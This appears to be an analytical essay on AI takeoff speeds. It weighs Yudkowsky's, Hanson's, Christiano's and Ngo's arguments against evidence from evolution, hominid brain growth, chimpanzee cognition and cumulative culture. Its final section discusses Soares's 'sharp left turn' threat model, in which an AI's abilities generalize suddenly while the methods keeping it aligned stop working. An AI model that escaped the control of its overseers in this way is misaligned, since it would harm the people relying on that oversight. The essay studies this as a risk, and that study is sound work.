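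Yudkowsky answered in *Observing Optimization* that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing. Suppose a mutation makes wolves 20 percent better at hunting but increases the energy each wolf uses by 10 percent. The new wolves replace the old ones, but if the supply of rabbits is fixed, the wolf population falls by about 9 percent. He would prefer to measure how quickly new adaptations replace old ones, or how much genetic information a species can maintain, and he expected sex to raise both. Fossils don't show either directly, and he could not even say whether sex should lead to more new species or fewer.

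Yudkowsky also denied that he ranked innovations by level. He said that some object-level inventions transform everything because they open up so many others, and he saw almost no change at the meta level between the first sexually reproducing animals and humans. Hanson had already asked why the next change to the meta level should bring an acceleration if past accelerations did not come from such changes. Yudkowsky answered that the past shows how much happened almost without recursion, and "just imagine what's going to happen when we add recursion".

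This answer protects the theory from the absence of visible accelerations, but it gives up most of the support that the record could have provided. If changes at the meta level need not be followed by accelerations, finding accelerations would not support the theory either. That leaves a causal argument that a better optimizer should find improvements faster. Hanson accepted a mild version of it, that changes at the meta level are probably bigger on average than others, but he doubted that an AI able to change its own design would know which changes were worth making.

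Even sorting innovations into levels is difficult. Yudkowsky called it a matter of taste whether cells belong to the meta level, and joked that his categories were already breaking down when he reached DNA. A commenter on *Life's Story Continues* suggested that cells may have succeeded because chemicals react faster in a small space, which would make them an object-level improvement. Sex is Yudkowsky's clearest example of a meta-level change, but biologists still disagree about why it is so widespread. The Simons Foundation's *Why Sex?* (2010) explains one reason for the puzzle. An exceptionally fit asexual organism can pass on its whole combination of genes, but sexual reproduction breaks such combinations up.

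In 1995, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published a list of major evolutionary transitions that includes the first groups of molecules inside a membrane, the genetic code, sex, many-celled organisms and human language. They argued that these transitions involved changes in how living things store and pass on information, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis well. But they saw no theoretical reason to expect lineages to grow more complex over time, and their list doesn't measure how much faster evolution became after each transition.

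### How much faster is a new optimizer?

Measuring how much faster engineers are than natural selection requires a unit for what both produce. Bits of optimization would work only if both had the same goal, but selection favours replication, while an engineer may want a bridge. Complexity is no easier to compare. Yudkowsky cites the biologist George Williams, who pointed out in 1966 that the "simple" liver fluke passes through separate forms in water, snails, grass and sheep. There is no agreed way to decide whether that makes it more advanced than a mammal.

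Timing a particular task avoids the need for a unit, but then the answer depends heavily on the task.

| Task | Selection | People | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 interdependent parts, 25-year generations | 1.9 million years | 5 hours | About 3 billion |
| The same parts in bacteria that divide every 20 minutes | 2.9 years | 5 hours | About 5,000 |
| A living cell from raw chemicals | 700 million years | Over 2 million years | At most 350 |

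These are rough calculations. The first two rows use the 768-generation figure and leave out the wait for each mutation to arise. The last row assumes that life began on Earth and that engineers make a cell tomorrow, and it counts human time from the first stone tools. Counting from a century ago instead raises the last ratio to about seven million. People are faster than natural selection in every row, so the history shows that a new optimizer can be far faster than the one that produced it. But the ratio for this single transition ranges from a few hundred to a few billion, and nobody can use it to calculate the ratio for the next transition.

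The next transition would also be of a different kind, because AI would replace minds that can plan with faster or better ones, whereas human engineers replaced a process that can't plan. Yudkowsky accepted that comparisons of this sort are "at best good for qualitative predictions". Yet *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him defining foom quantitatively, as a rise in capability over weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and the sequence from replicators to engineers gives no reason to expect the shorter timescale.

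The origin of life may also be a poor guide to how predictable the next change is. Yudkowsky stressed that no one could have predicted the first replicator from earlier trends. A commenter on *The First World Takeover* replied that Hanson's position was different because his models already predicted a drastic change, through software copies of human brains. If those models are roughly right, the fact that the first replicator was unpredictable is not a reason to discard them.

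## What hominid fossils say about returns to better brains

Natural selection and human engineering are too different to compare with a single ratio, but the optimizer stayed the same over the last five million years of human evolution, so progress at different times can be compared. Yudkowsky points out that selection worked in much the same way throughout the evolution of mammals, with no new invention on the scale of sex. The brains of human ancestors grew from about the size of a chimpanzee's to about four times that. If brains get much harder to improve as they get better, progress should have slowed down, but he argued in 2013 that it had not. He reasoned that if blind selection got steady returns from improving brains, minds that set out to improve themselves should get accelerating returns.

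He calls the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees hominids, though most biologists now say hominins.

### The timing argument

Yudkowsky counts 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a small brain, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years from there to *Homo sapiens*. At a constant rate of selection, the second step would have taken 32 million years if it had needed ten times as much selection as the first.

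He admits that the names of fossil species do not mark equal steps in ability, and that picking three other fossils could give a different ratio. But he replies that throat shapes, preserved tools, traces of campfires and a graph of brain volume all seem to show ability rising in a straight line or somewhat faster. Of these, only brain volume has a long numerical record. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a review of the evidence on human evolution, rates brain volume as the best resolved of the three traits it compares.

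*When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues, 2021) compiles 985 skull volumes from the last ten million years. Brains stayed at about 450 cubic centimetres (cc) from 3.5 to 2.0 million years ago. With two late, small-brained species left out, the best fit had volume growing by about 7 percent per million years until 2.1 million years ago, then by about 124 percent per million years until 1.5 million years ago, and by about 55 percent per million years after that. Starting from 450 cc at 2.1 million years ago, these rates give about 735 cc at 1.5 million years ago and 1,410 cc near the present, or gains of roughly 470 cc per million years in the first period and 450 in the second. In this fit, growth after 2.1 million years ago was therefore nearly constant in cubic centimetres, although the percentage rate fell by more than half.

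Other analyses disagree about how brain growth changed over time. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, found two periods of growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from 0.7 million to 10,000 years ago, each following a long period of little change. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found faster growth in more recent lineages. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also supports acceleration, in brain size relative to body size. None found anything close to a tenfold slowdown, so on this measure Yudkowsky's reply holds up. But brains that barely changed for over a million years and then grew quickly are not good evidence of steady returns to steady selection.

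Another result from Gingerich gives reason to doubt that elapsed time measures how much selection acted on brain size. He estimates that brain volume typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations per generation, about the same as biologists see in living species. Most of these changes must have cancelled out. If they had all been increases, and the standard deviation had always been about 10 percent of brain volume, brains could have grown from 450 cc to modern size in about 80 generations, or 2,000 years. Selection was evidently able to enlarge brains much faster than it did. The growth probably took two million years because larger brains took that long to become worth having, which depends on food, tools and social life as well as on how hard brains are to improve.

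Estimates of extinct species' abilities provide no independent check on how ability grows with brain size. *The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023) scores the general ability of extinct primates, but it infers the scores from brain volume. It also describes an older formula, which multiplies brain volume in cc by 0.05 and subtracts 7.2 to get a learning score. That formula assumes that each additional cc adds the same amount of ability.

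### The energy argument

By Yudkowsky's figure, the human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to the immune system or muscle. In a species near equilibrium, an extra unit of energy should add about the same number of surviving offspring wherever the body uses it, because otherwise selection would shift energy to the better use.

A mutation might let the brain do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy. If its owner can already outwit any deer and gains nothing from more thinking, selection should favor a smaller brain and leave the saved energy for other uses. But hominid brains grew, so he concludes that more thinking was still producing more offspring and larger brains were still producing more thinking. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, people may buy so much more light that they spend more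 on it in total.

How much this rules out depends on the curve relating thinking to its rewards. Suppose each unit of brain needs one unit of food and the best brain size is 100 units. A mutation then doubles the amount of thinking, T, that each unit of brain does.

| Food gained from thinking | Best brain size before | Best brain size after | Thinking after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more once T reaches 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
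| 100 × ln T | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 20 × √T | 100 | 200 | 400 |

In the logarithmic case, one more unit of thinking brings in 100/T units of food. Before the mutation, a unit of brain does one unit of thinking, so growth is worthwhile until T reaches 100. After the mutation, a unit of brain does two units of thinking and brings in 200/T units of food, so growth is worthwhile until T reaches 200, which still takes 100 units of brain. In the square-root case, one more unit of thinking brings in 10/√T units of food. After the mutation, a unit of brain brings in 20/√T, so growth is worthwhile until T reaches 400, which takes 200 units of brain.

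Hominid brain growth therefore counts against logarithmic returns, the kind that would make self-improvement fizzle out. It does not show that returns were constant, because the brain still grows under square-root returns, where four times as much thinking brings in only twice as much food. The argument supports little more than Yudkowsky's claim that returns were not *sharply* diminishing.

The argument also depends on energy having stayed about as hard to get. If food becomes easier to get, so that feeding a unit of brain takes a quarter of the effort, the best brain size in the logarithmic case rises from 100 to 400 with no improvement in how the brain works. Easier access to energy is a serious rival explanation, since DeSilva and colleagues list several ways that early *Homo* may have freed up energy, including a richer diet, cooking, and help with raising children.

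Tools could also have made thinking more valuable. *Human Brain Evolution in a Malthusian Economy* (Chu 2024) models families who inherit different brain sizes and live by hunting and gathering. Larger brains bring in more food but also use more, and average brain size rises as long as the extra food brought in exceeds the extra food used. Stone tools and fire increase the extra food a larger brain brings in. In one version of the model, better tools keep raising the best brain size, but never past a ceiling that depends on the resources needed for brain tissue and for raising children.

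A brain can also stop growing because one part of it scales badly. Yudkowsky's example is a meal of one hot dog and one bun. Each bun takes one unit of work, but the first hot dog takes one unit, the second takes two, and so on, so nine meals take 54 units. A machine that makes buns without any work would free nine units, but the tenth hot dog takes ten, so 54 units would still not be enough for a tenth meal.

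### When brains stopped growing

The last 300,000 years fit the energy argument less well. *Human brains have shrunk*, a 2023 paper by DeSilva's group, gives an average brain size of 1,458 cc for 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls from before the end of the last Ice Age, with no trend over time. Fourteen Neanderthals averaged 1,459 cc. Averages vary between samples, and *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives a Neanderthal mean of 1,415 cc overall but 1,567 cc for ten late specimens.

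The width of the birth canal limits head size, which might explain why hominid brains stopped getting larger. Yudkowsky doubts that this limit was firm, because Neanderthals may have had larger brains and some people today have unusually large heads without harm to their mothers. He concedes that in recent evolution the returns on larger brains, or on thinking itself, may have levelled off. If people's brains were meanwhile getting better at thinking, that would resemble the logarithmic row of the table, where the brain does more but stays the same size.

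Researchers dispute whether brains have since shrunk. DeSilva and colleagues found a drop that began about 3,000 years ago and suggested that people no longer needed such large brains once groups could store and share knowledge. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, replied that only 23 of the skulls were between 5,000 and 1,000 years old, while more than half of the sample came from the last century. When they replaced the individual skulls with an average for each century, the drop disappeared.

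DeSilva's group answered that averaging by century can give one odd skull as much weight as hundreds of others. They revised their data, compared Ice Age skulls with several modern collections, and again found a reduction of 100 to 150 cc. Neither side finds any growth in brain size. The evidence that brains are smaller now than in the Ice Age seems fairly good because it doesn't depend on knowing when the decline began, but the date of 3,000 years ago is much less secure.

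### More neurons or better wiring

Yudkowsky thinks most of the differences between human and chimpanzee brains are "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning they lie in how the brain works and not in its size. He argues that selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain were enough to make a human, the evolution of *Homo sapiens* would have taken much less time.

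The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found a way to count brain cells by dissolving tissue into a uniform suspension and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. In 2009 she reported that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. Among primates, the number of neurons rises roughly in proportion to brain mass. The human count is close to what this rule predicts for a primate brain of human size, so by this measure the human brain is an ordinary primate brain scaled up. The same rule predicts about 28 billion neurons for a chimpanzee, a third of the human number.

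That makes a special human kind of brain tissue unlikely, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because a neuron count doesn't show how the neurons are connected. He himself says human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains with a larger prefrontal cortex and "any number of neural tweaks". Small-brained species give his view some support. *Homo floresiensis* had a brain of about 430 cc and, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, could make sophisticated tools.

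His argument from timing is weaker. Brains may have grown slowly because food was scarce, no matter how good their algorithms were. Herculano-Houzel takes this possibility seriously. In a 2012 paper that Chu cites, she and Karina Fonseca-Azevedo argued that cooking may be an important reason why brains later grew so fast.

Skulls preserve the volume of the brain and the shape of its surface, so they cannot show whether human ability exceeds chimpanzee ability mainly because of extra neurons or better wiring. If extra neurons were the main cause, tripling the hardware was enough to get from chimpanzee to human ability, and an AI might gain a great deal just by running on more computers. If better wiring was the main cause, the fossils contain little evidence about returns to hardware, and an AI would have to find better algorithms.

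### The missing runner-up

The third part of the argument is that only one species dominates by intelligence. Yudkowsky reasons that if each improvement were harder than the last, the leading species would slow down and others would mostly catch up. For example, full grammar should then have taken hominids much longer to evolve than protolanguage, which is roughly words without grammar, and chimpanzees should have reached protolanguage in the meantime. He contrasts intelligence with poison, which millions of species use without any one getting far ahead.

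The comparison with chimpanzees leaves out much closer competitors. Neanderthals had brains as large as those of *Homo sapiens* and survived until about 40,000 years ago. Püschel and colleagues found that most brain growth happened within species, which suggests that brains were growing in several lineages at the same time. For most of the last half-million years, our lineage had a competitor whose brains kept pace with ours, at least in volume.

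Yudkowsky's observation about the runners-up seems to be the weakest of his three. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* attributes the disappearance of the other hominins to the planning ability of modern humans. If a small lead was enough to drive out close competitors, only one species would be left whether returns to better brains were rising or falling. Chimpanzees may have gained less from intelligence where they lived, and Yudkowsky accepts that evolution doesn't always produce the same result even in similar species.

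### Stronger selection on brains

So far the argument has treated selection as a constant input, which it probably wasn't. The more that hominids did with their brains, the more their survival depended on having good ones. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that brains came under a thousand times as much selection after *Homo erectus* as before. The step to *Homo sapiens* could then have been very hard and still have taken only 1.8 million years. (Christiano has a related objection, about abilities that evolution had barely selected for until late.)

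Yudkowsky replies in part that selection can only work so fast, because mutations that depend on each other have to spread one after another, and only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees. He therefore isn't surprised that both have the same basic anatomy. He agrees that selection on brains very likely became stronger, and says this could explain why the growth in brain volume seems to accelerate even if the returns to selection were only constant.

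He also argues that the benefit of each mutation can't have fallen very far. The mutation with a 3 percent advantage in the earlier example had a 6 percent chance of taking hold and took about 768 generations to spread. With an advantage of only 0.03 percent, the chance falls to 0.06 percent and the time rises to about 77,000 generations, or 1.9 million years, which is longer than the whole interval from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. If successive mutations had brought such small advantages, hardly any evolution would have happened in that interval.

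This sets a minimum for the advantage in offspring, but the claim at issue is about intelligence. The same improvement in foresight might give a solitary animal 0.3 percent more offspring, but give 3 percent more to an animal that lives by making tools and dealing with clever neighbours. A mutation with a tenth of that improvement would then spread as well in the toolmaker as the full improvement does in the solitary animal. The gain in intelligence per mutation could therefore have fallen tenfold without slowing evolution.

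Yudkowsky acknowledges this gap, citing runaway sexual selection, in which everyone prefers the mate who seems even slightly cleverer. He says such cases should lower estimates of the returns that carry over to an AI, because an AI gets no outsized reward for being slightly better at a scientific problem. Overall, he thinks finding diminishing returns in the fossil record takes a "baroque interpretation." But ordinary social life could also inflate the rewards for being slightly cleverer, and nobody has measured by how much.

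Intelligence also does not always lead to more children. John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's usual example of extreme intelligence, had one child. Among living humans, brain size and IQ correlate at about 0.3, but childhood nutrition and disease could affect both. Yudkowsky concludes little from this except that a brain 25 percent larger than average does not make someone superintelligent, since some people already have brains that large and are not superintelligent.

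### Hard steps and lucky planets

Intelligence has to evolve on a planet before anyone there can ask how it happened. It may almost never evolve, and the short time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* may have been extraordinary luck.

Yudkowsky answers with a result from Hanson and from a later analysis by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. If many people each have five hours to pick five locks in order, and the easiest lock takes ten hours on average and the hardest a hundred, almost everyone will fail. For the lucky few who finish, the openings are scattered at random over the five hours, and the hundred-hour lock takes no longer on average than the ten-hour one. So if evolution had to take several very unlikely steps, observers should find them spread widely over their planet's history.

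Human evolution looks too quick to have been a very unlikely step. If five such steps fall at random over four billion years, the average gap is about 670 million years. A particular gap has about a 0.6 percent chance of being under five million years and about a 6 percent chance of being under 50 million, roughly the time since human ancestors were at the level of a mouse. A very unlikely step could more easily have come earlier, for example at the origin of life or of many-celled organisms.

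This is a good answer to the worry about luck. But it doesn't show how quickly ordinary improvements get harder, because a hard step in this sense is a single rare event rather than a gradual rise in difficulty.

### From evolution to engineering

Even a correct curve for natural selection might not apply to engineers. Yudkowsky proposes treating it as an upper limit on how difficult the same problem is for them. Evolution has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times because half-finished versions are useless, whereas an engineer can picture the whole wheel and then build it. He expects planning and abstraction to succeed in many places where blind search stalls, and seldom to stall where blind search succeeds. The origin of life may be an exception, since he noted in 2013 that engineers had not yet built a fully self-replicating system.

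An upper limit doesn't determine the shape of the curve below it. He imagines that engineers take 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. Both steps could be far easier for engineers than they were for evolution, and the second could still take longer than the first. He would be "astonished" by this outcome, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to reach *Homo erectus* and then under two million more to reach *Homo sapiens*. Humans and chimpanzees share nearly all their brain structures, so he compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake, which someone who has managed to bake the cake should be able to make.

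The comparison assumes that engineers build the parts in the order evolution did, but they don't have to. Yudkowsky notes that chess programs beat people without playing the way people do and without gaining any other human ability. If an AI reached the performance of *Homo erectus* in a similar way, he says, the remaining step might be slow. So the icing argument applies best to an AI whose design resembles a brain.

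The fossils are strong evidence against one argument for doubting superhuman AI. Yudkowsky had heard people argue that each fixed gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, without noticing that the same rule would apply to their own ancestors. Human brains are about three times as large as those of *Australopithecus*, not a hundred times. A rule that each gain needs ten times as much selection also fits the fossils poorly, unless selection on brains increased enough to meet that requirement. A milder rule, that each gain needs twice the hardware, could still hold if the whole distance from ape to human amounts to only one or two gains, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence that would rule this out.

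The fossil record is consistent with a very wide range of returns to better brains. If the reward in the food example rises as T^p, where p = 0.5 is the square root, doubling the brain's efficiency makes the best brain size 8 percent larger when p is 0.1 and 512 times as large when p is 0.9. The growth of the human brain could therefore reflect a large algorithmic improvement with poor returns or a small one with excellent returns. Food that was easier to get could account for some of the growth in either case. Telling these possibilities apart would require knowing how much better a modern human brain works than an *Australopithecus* brain of the same size would.

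## Why humans pulled away from chimpanzees

We can't test how well extinct relatives such as *Australopithecus* thought, but we can compare ourselves with chimpanzees, whose ancestors separated from ours roughly six million years ago. Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and fish for termites with twigs, while people have built cities and landed on the Moon. The brains of the two species differ much less than their achievements do. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that a small improvement to a mind can enormously increase what it can do, and that AI could make a similar jump in a short time.

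Other explanations fit the same facts. Christiano thinks chimpanzees lack technology because natural selection never favored the abilities that produce it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes most of the human advantage to cumulative culture, the knowledge that people pass on and add to over generations. If either is right, the comparison gives less reason to expect a jump in AI.

### A change in what selection favored

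Christiano made his argument in *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay that the AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He argues that chimpanzees gain little from designing technology or building up a culture, so there may be simple changes to their brains that would make them much better at both but that selection never favored. Once these abilities became useful to human ancestors, selection could favor the simple changes one after another, and technological ability rose rapidly.

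Besides lacking foresight, natural selection acts mainly on individuals, while much of the benefit of culture goes to the group, since someone who teaches a skill to the next generation gains little from it. Christiano concludes that progress is usually continuous on the measure an optimizer is working on but can be abrupt on any other. AI developers want useful systems and will continue to, so he expects usefulness to rise without a comparable jump. He still expects rapid change. In his "slow takeoff", world output doubles within some four-year period, growing about 19 percent a year, before it first doubles within a single year.

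He also put a limit on how much the chimpanzee comparison can prove. Suppose a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people was certain to appear if intelligence naturally increases abruptly. If it naturally increases smoothly, a late change in what selection favored could still produce the gap, and someone might have given that a 30 percent chance in advance. Seeing the gap then multiplies that person's odds of abruptness by 1/0.3, or about 3.3, which would raise an initial probability of 20 percent to 45 percent.

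In a written discussion with Christiano in September 2021, Yudkowsky answered that theories that explain away a few awkward data points often deserve a low prior probability. With a prior of 5 percent instead of 30, the same person would end at 83 percent. But 5 percent seems too low for this theory, because abilities become more or less useful to animals whenever their surroundings change.

Yudkowsky's main objection is harder to answer. A change in what selection favored may explain why brains began to improve in a new direction, but it doesn't explain why they gained so many other abilities too. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting neighbors produced brains that can also do nuclear physics, which selection never favored. Because the genetic changes were few, he infers that some small changes to a mind produce whole groups of abilities at once, whatever is being optimized. He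 complained that Christiano assumed smooth progress as the default and then explained away the exception.

Yudkowsky conceded that the curve should look at least somewhat different when people aim for generality, since evolution never selected for it. He also found it very plausible that the first general AI will have a less sophisticated brain than a chimpanzee. This brings him fairly close to Christiano, who expects general but weak systems to come early. They still disagree about how long the systems would stay weak, because Yudkowsky expects developers to give a promising system a hundred times more computing power as soon as they see what it can do.

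Christiano replied that if cultural change speeds up gradually, it overtakes genetic change when the two are equally fast, not when it is already a million times faster. He argued that AI should likewise overtake human researchers while working at roughly their pace, so its impact should first double in about a year rather than in seconds. Yudkowsky asked when in hominid history intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. Nobody knows, but that doesn't rule out a gradual crossover.

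His better reply was that the time around the crossing may be short. People went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI in about 10,000 years, which is very fast for evolution, and he suggested that the equivalent for AI could be a month. But this depends on using evolution's timescale. On a human timescale, 10,000 years is about 400 generations, and it isn't obvious which timescale is the right comparison for an AI company.

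*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* reaches a conclusion similar to Yudkowsky's by picturing all possible minds as a landscape in which height represents ability. Evolution moves through it in small steps, so a very fast rise suggests a cliff. A process that always moves in the steepest direction should meet more cliffs when it optimizes for ability directly. A commenter defended Christiano, arguing that evolution started to climb toward intelligence very late and may then have made fast but continuous progress. Fossil evidence supports the commenter's argument, since brains took about two million years to reach their present size, which looks more like a steep slope than a cliff.

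### Whether developers would overlook something simple

Ngo divided Christiano's argument into two questions. He gave a 50 percent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs.

On the first question, he considered three reasons why no other species has advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching:

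| Main reason | Ngo's credence | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The skills are not very useful without nearly human reasoning and social ability | 40% | An ability may suddenly become valuable once others are in place |
| Selection does not favor the skills directly | 45% | Developers who select for usefulness may avoid the jump |
| The skills are too complex for such species to acquire | 15% | An ability may suddenly become easy to add once others are in place |

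Research by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how accurately animals copy each other gives some support to the first reason. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through ten holders on average before a copy fails. At 95 percent it passes through twenty, and at 99 percent through a hundred. Steady improvements in copying therefore bring increasingly large gains in how long skills last. One reader objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others. A species might learn to pass on fishing long before house-building, so its total stock of skills could grow smoothly.

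One argument for the second reason is that language needs both a speaker and a listener, and the listener may give nothing in return or the speaker may lie. But other helpful behavior has evolved despite the same obstacles, often by starting among relatives, and Laland thinks language did too. Ngo still gave the second reason the highest credence because he could imagine breeders giving chimpanzees useful cultural skills within a few thousand years.

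On the second question, he pointed out that AI researchers have missed important ideas before. Many of them dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the limits of simple networks. An overlooked idea can also become more powerful as compute grows. Suppose performance rises with the tenth root of compute, and an insight changes this to the fifth root. With 1,000 units of compute, the insight doubles performance from about 2 to about 4. With ten billion units, it raises performance from 10 to 100. If compute instead makes up for missing insights, its growth would make progress smoother. Ngo guessed that AI used to work in this smoother way but had moved toward the pattern in which compute makes insights more powerful.

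In the comments, one reader reasoned that if Christiano needs a yes to both questions, he has only a 15 percent chance of being right, and asked why Ngo had moved so little toward a fast takeoff. Ngo answered that each added level of detail made him less confident that he was arguing about the right thing.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, thought the questions missed Christiano's point. He imagined studying physics for years and then learning abstract algebra quickly because a problem in general relativity required it. A graph of his algebra skill would show a sudden jump, even though his physics had improved steadily and nothing about algebra itself makes progress abrupt. He argued that even developers no cleverer than evolution would make steady progress if they always judged AIs by their usefulness. Ngo replied that developers can look in the wrong direction for years and then find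 a big improvement all at once. He proposed a thought experiment where breeders select monkeys for progress toward a technological civilization. Shah expected this to produce much smoother progress than in human history, while Ngo leaned slightly the other way.

Shah seems right that what people select for matters more than how clever they are. But developers may be unable to select for usefulness directly. Ngo and *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* both point out that developers train AIs on substitutes they can measure. OpenAI's GPT-3 learned to predict text, and many of its useful abilities came as by-products. Usefulness would then be a side effect of training, as technology was a side effect of natural selection. Christiano accepts that this often happens within a single training process, but he doesn't think it happens across the field, where developers keep comparing finished systems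 and building on the best ones. His answer works if they compare systems often and each new one is only a little stronger than the last. A wild animal has to do everything for itself, but people can do the parts of a job that an AI does badly, which Ngo gives as another reason for usefulness to rise smoothly.

### Knowledge that no one person could discover

Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their success less to individual cleverness than to what they learn from each other. Some of his evidence concerns explorers who starved where local people lived well. In 1861, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. They ate nardoo, a local fern, without the preparation that the Yandruwandha people used to make it safe. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills died, while King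 joined the Yandruwandha and survived. In the Arctic, all 129 men of John Franklin's expedition died after ice trapped their ships in 1846, in a region where Inuit had long lived by hunting.

These are dramatic cases, and a region that feeds a few families of skilled hunters might not feed a hundred sailors, even if the sailors had the same skills. But the cases show that people with ordinary human brains can fail to work out a local technique for finding or preparing food even when their lives depend on it.

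Isolated groups provide better evidence, because their skills changed while their brains stayed the same. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Inuit in northwest Greenland who knew how to make kayaks and bows. The survivors went without both until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in the 1860s and taught them how to make them again. In Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, people stopped making bone tools and stopped eating fish.

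In a 2004 paper, Henrich modelled how this could happen. Each of N people tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous generation. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but copies vary by an amount β, and a few turn out better than the original. Average skill changes each generation by −α + β(0.577 + ln N), so it rises only if N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577). A moderately harder skill can therefore require a much larger population. When α/β is 7, the group needs about 620 people, and when it is 9, about 4,500.

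Krist Vaesen and colleagues disputed this explanation in 2016, arguing that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence doesn't support a general link between population size and the complexity of tools. Tasmanians may also have abandoned some techniques because they were no longer worth the effort. This second doubt doesn't apply to the Greenland case, since the Inuit took up kayaks and bows again as soon as someone could teach them.

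In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On problems about space, quantity and causes, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68 percent. On tests of communication, learning from others and understanding their intentions, the children averaged about 74 percent and the chimpanzees about 36 percent. Human testers may have given the children an advantage on the social tests, and toddlers' brains still have years of growth ahead. Even so, the results suggest that the human lead begins with learning from others.

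Lewis Dean and colleagues tested cumulative learning in 2012 with a puzzle box that had three stages, each building on the one before. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. In five of eight groups of children, at least two reached it within two and a half hours. The successful children taught and imitated one another and shared their rewards.

This evidence makes it unlikely that a single human brain is as far ahead of a chimpanzee's as a Moon rocket is ahead of a termite stick. It doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, since the ability to learn from others also depends on the brain, and a modest change to the brain still had enormous effects. But it does change the forecast for AI, because language models train on human writing from the start and so never resemble a chimpanzee that is about to acquire culture.

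### Gains that happen only once

If culture explains most of the human lead over chimpanzees, there may be no further lead of that size to gain, a possibility Yudkowsky considered in 2013. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better, so the Moon landing overstates what one human brain can do. He compares this to a portfolio of stocks and bonds that returned 20 percent last year, where, given that total, a higher return on the stocks implies a lower return on the bonds.

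He first responds to his own argument by saying that the causes can't be cleanly separated. Chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. But no single human brain discovered electricity and put it to use. Speech and writing let people build on each other's thinking across populations and centuries, and a species can make that transition only once.

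People may have barely crossed that threshold, though. AIs might copy complete skills to one another and duplicate their best thinkers by the thousand. How much this would add depends on how the returns to sharing diminish. As a simple illustration, suppose the best-informed member of a group benefits from 1 + cN units of thinking, where 1 is its own thinking and c is the share it receives of what N others have thought. With a hundred million members, raising c from zero to 1 percent multiplies the total by about a million. Raising it from 1 to 100 percent multiplies the total by only another 100.

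The formula reproduces Yudkowsky's example: a thousand minds that share 1 percent have 11 units each, while a hundred million that share nothing have one each. But a thousand minds that share everything have only 1,001 units each, far fewer than the million each that a hundred million minds have when they share 1 percent. So a small group of AIs with perfect communication would not necessarily surpass humanity, although an AI population as large as humanity would have a hundredfold advantage. Yudkowsky also cites the printing press as evidence against a single threshold, because the gains that followed it seem larger than those from speech or writing.

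He takes less seriously the idea that humans have crossed a threshold of generality and can now understand anything. The usual argument for it is that a person with enough time and paper could simulate any computer by hand. But an immortal mouse could in principle do this too, and a person who simulated John von Neumann's brain this way would still not understand the linear algebra the simulated von Neumann was doing.

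Yudkowsky admits that growth records can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time gains. He is willing to believe that human ancestors crossed such thresholds, but extremely sceptical that all the big ones are in the past. That is reasonable, since an AI could change itself in ways that people can't. But the possibility of another threshold doesn't show how large the gain from crossing it would be, which the chimpanzee comparison was supposed to show.

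### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of Yudkowsky's institute, predicted a "sharp left turn" in AI. He argued that at some point an AI's abilities will suddenly start to generalize across many domains, while the methods that kept its behavior in line with human wishes stop working. Supporters often compare this with the way human brains outpaced the evolution that produced them. Training might likewise produce something inside an AI that learns much faster than the training process.

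Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the human jump had a specific cause that AI training lacks. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Once human culture passed some of this learning on, progress could happen at the speed of learning instead of the speed of natural selection.

Pope estimates that culture moves roughly 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. He assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.26 billion over a 20-year generation, while selection makes one update per generation. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the lasting stock of culture, about 126,000 updates per generation remain.

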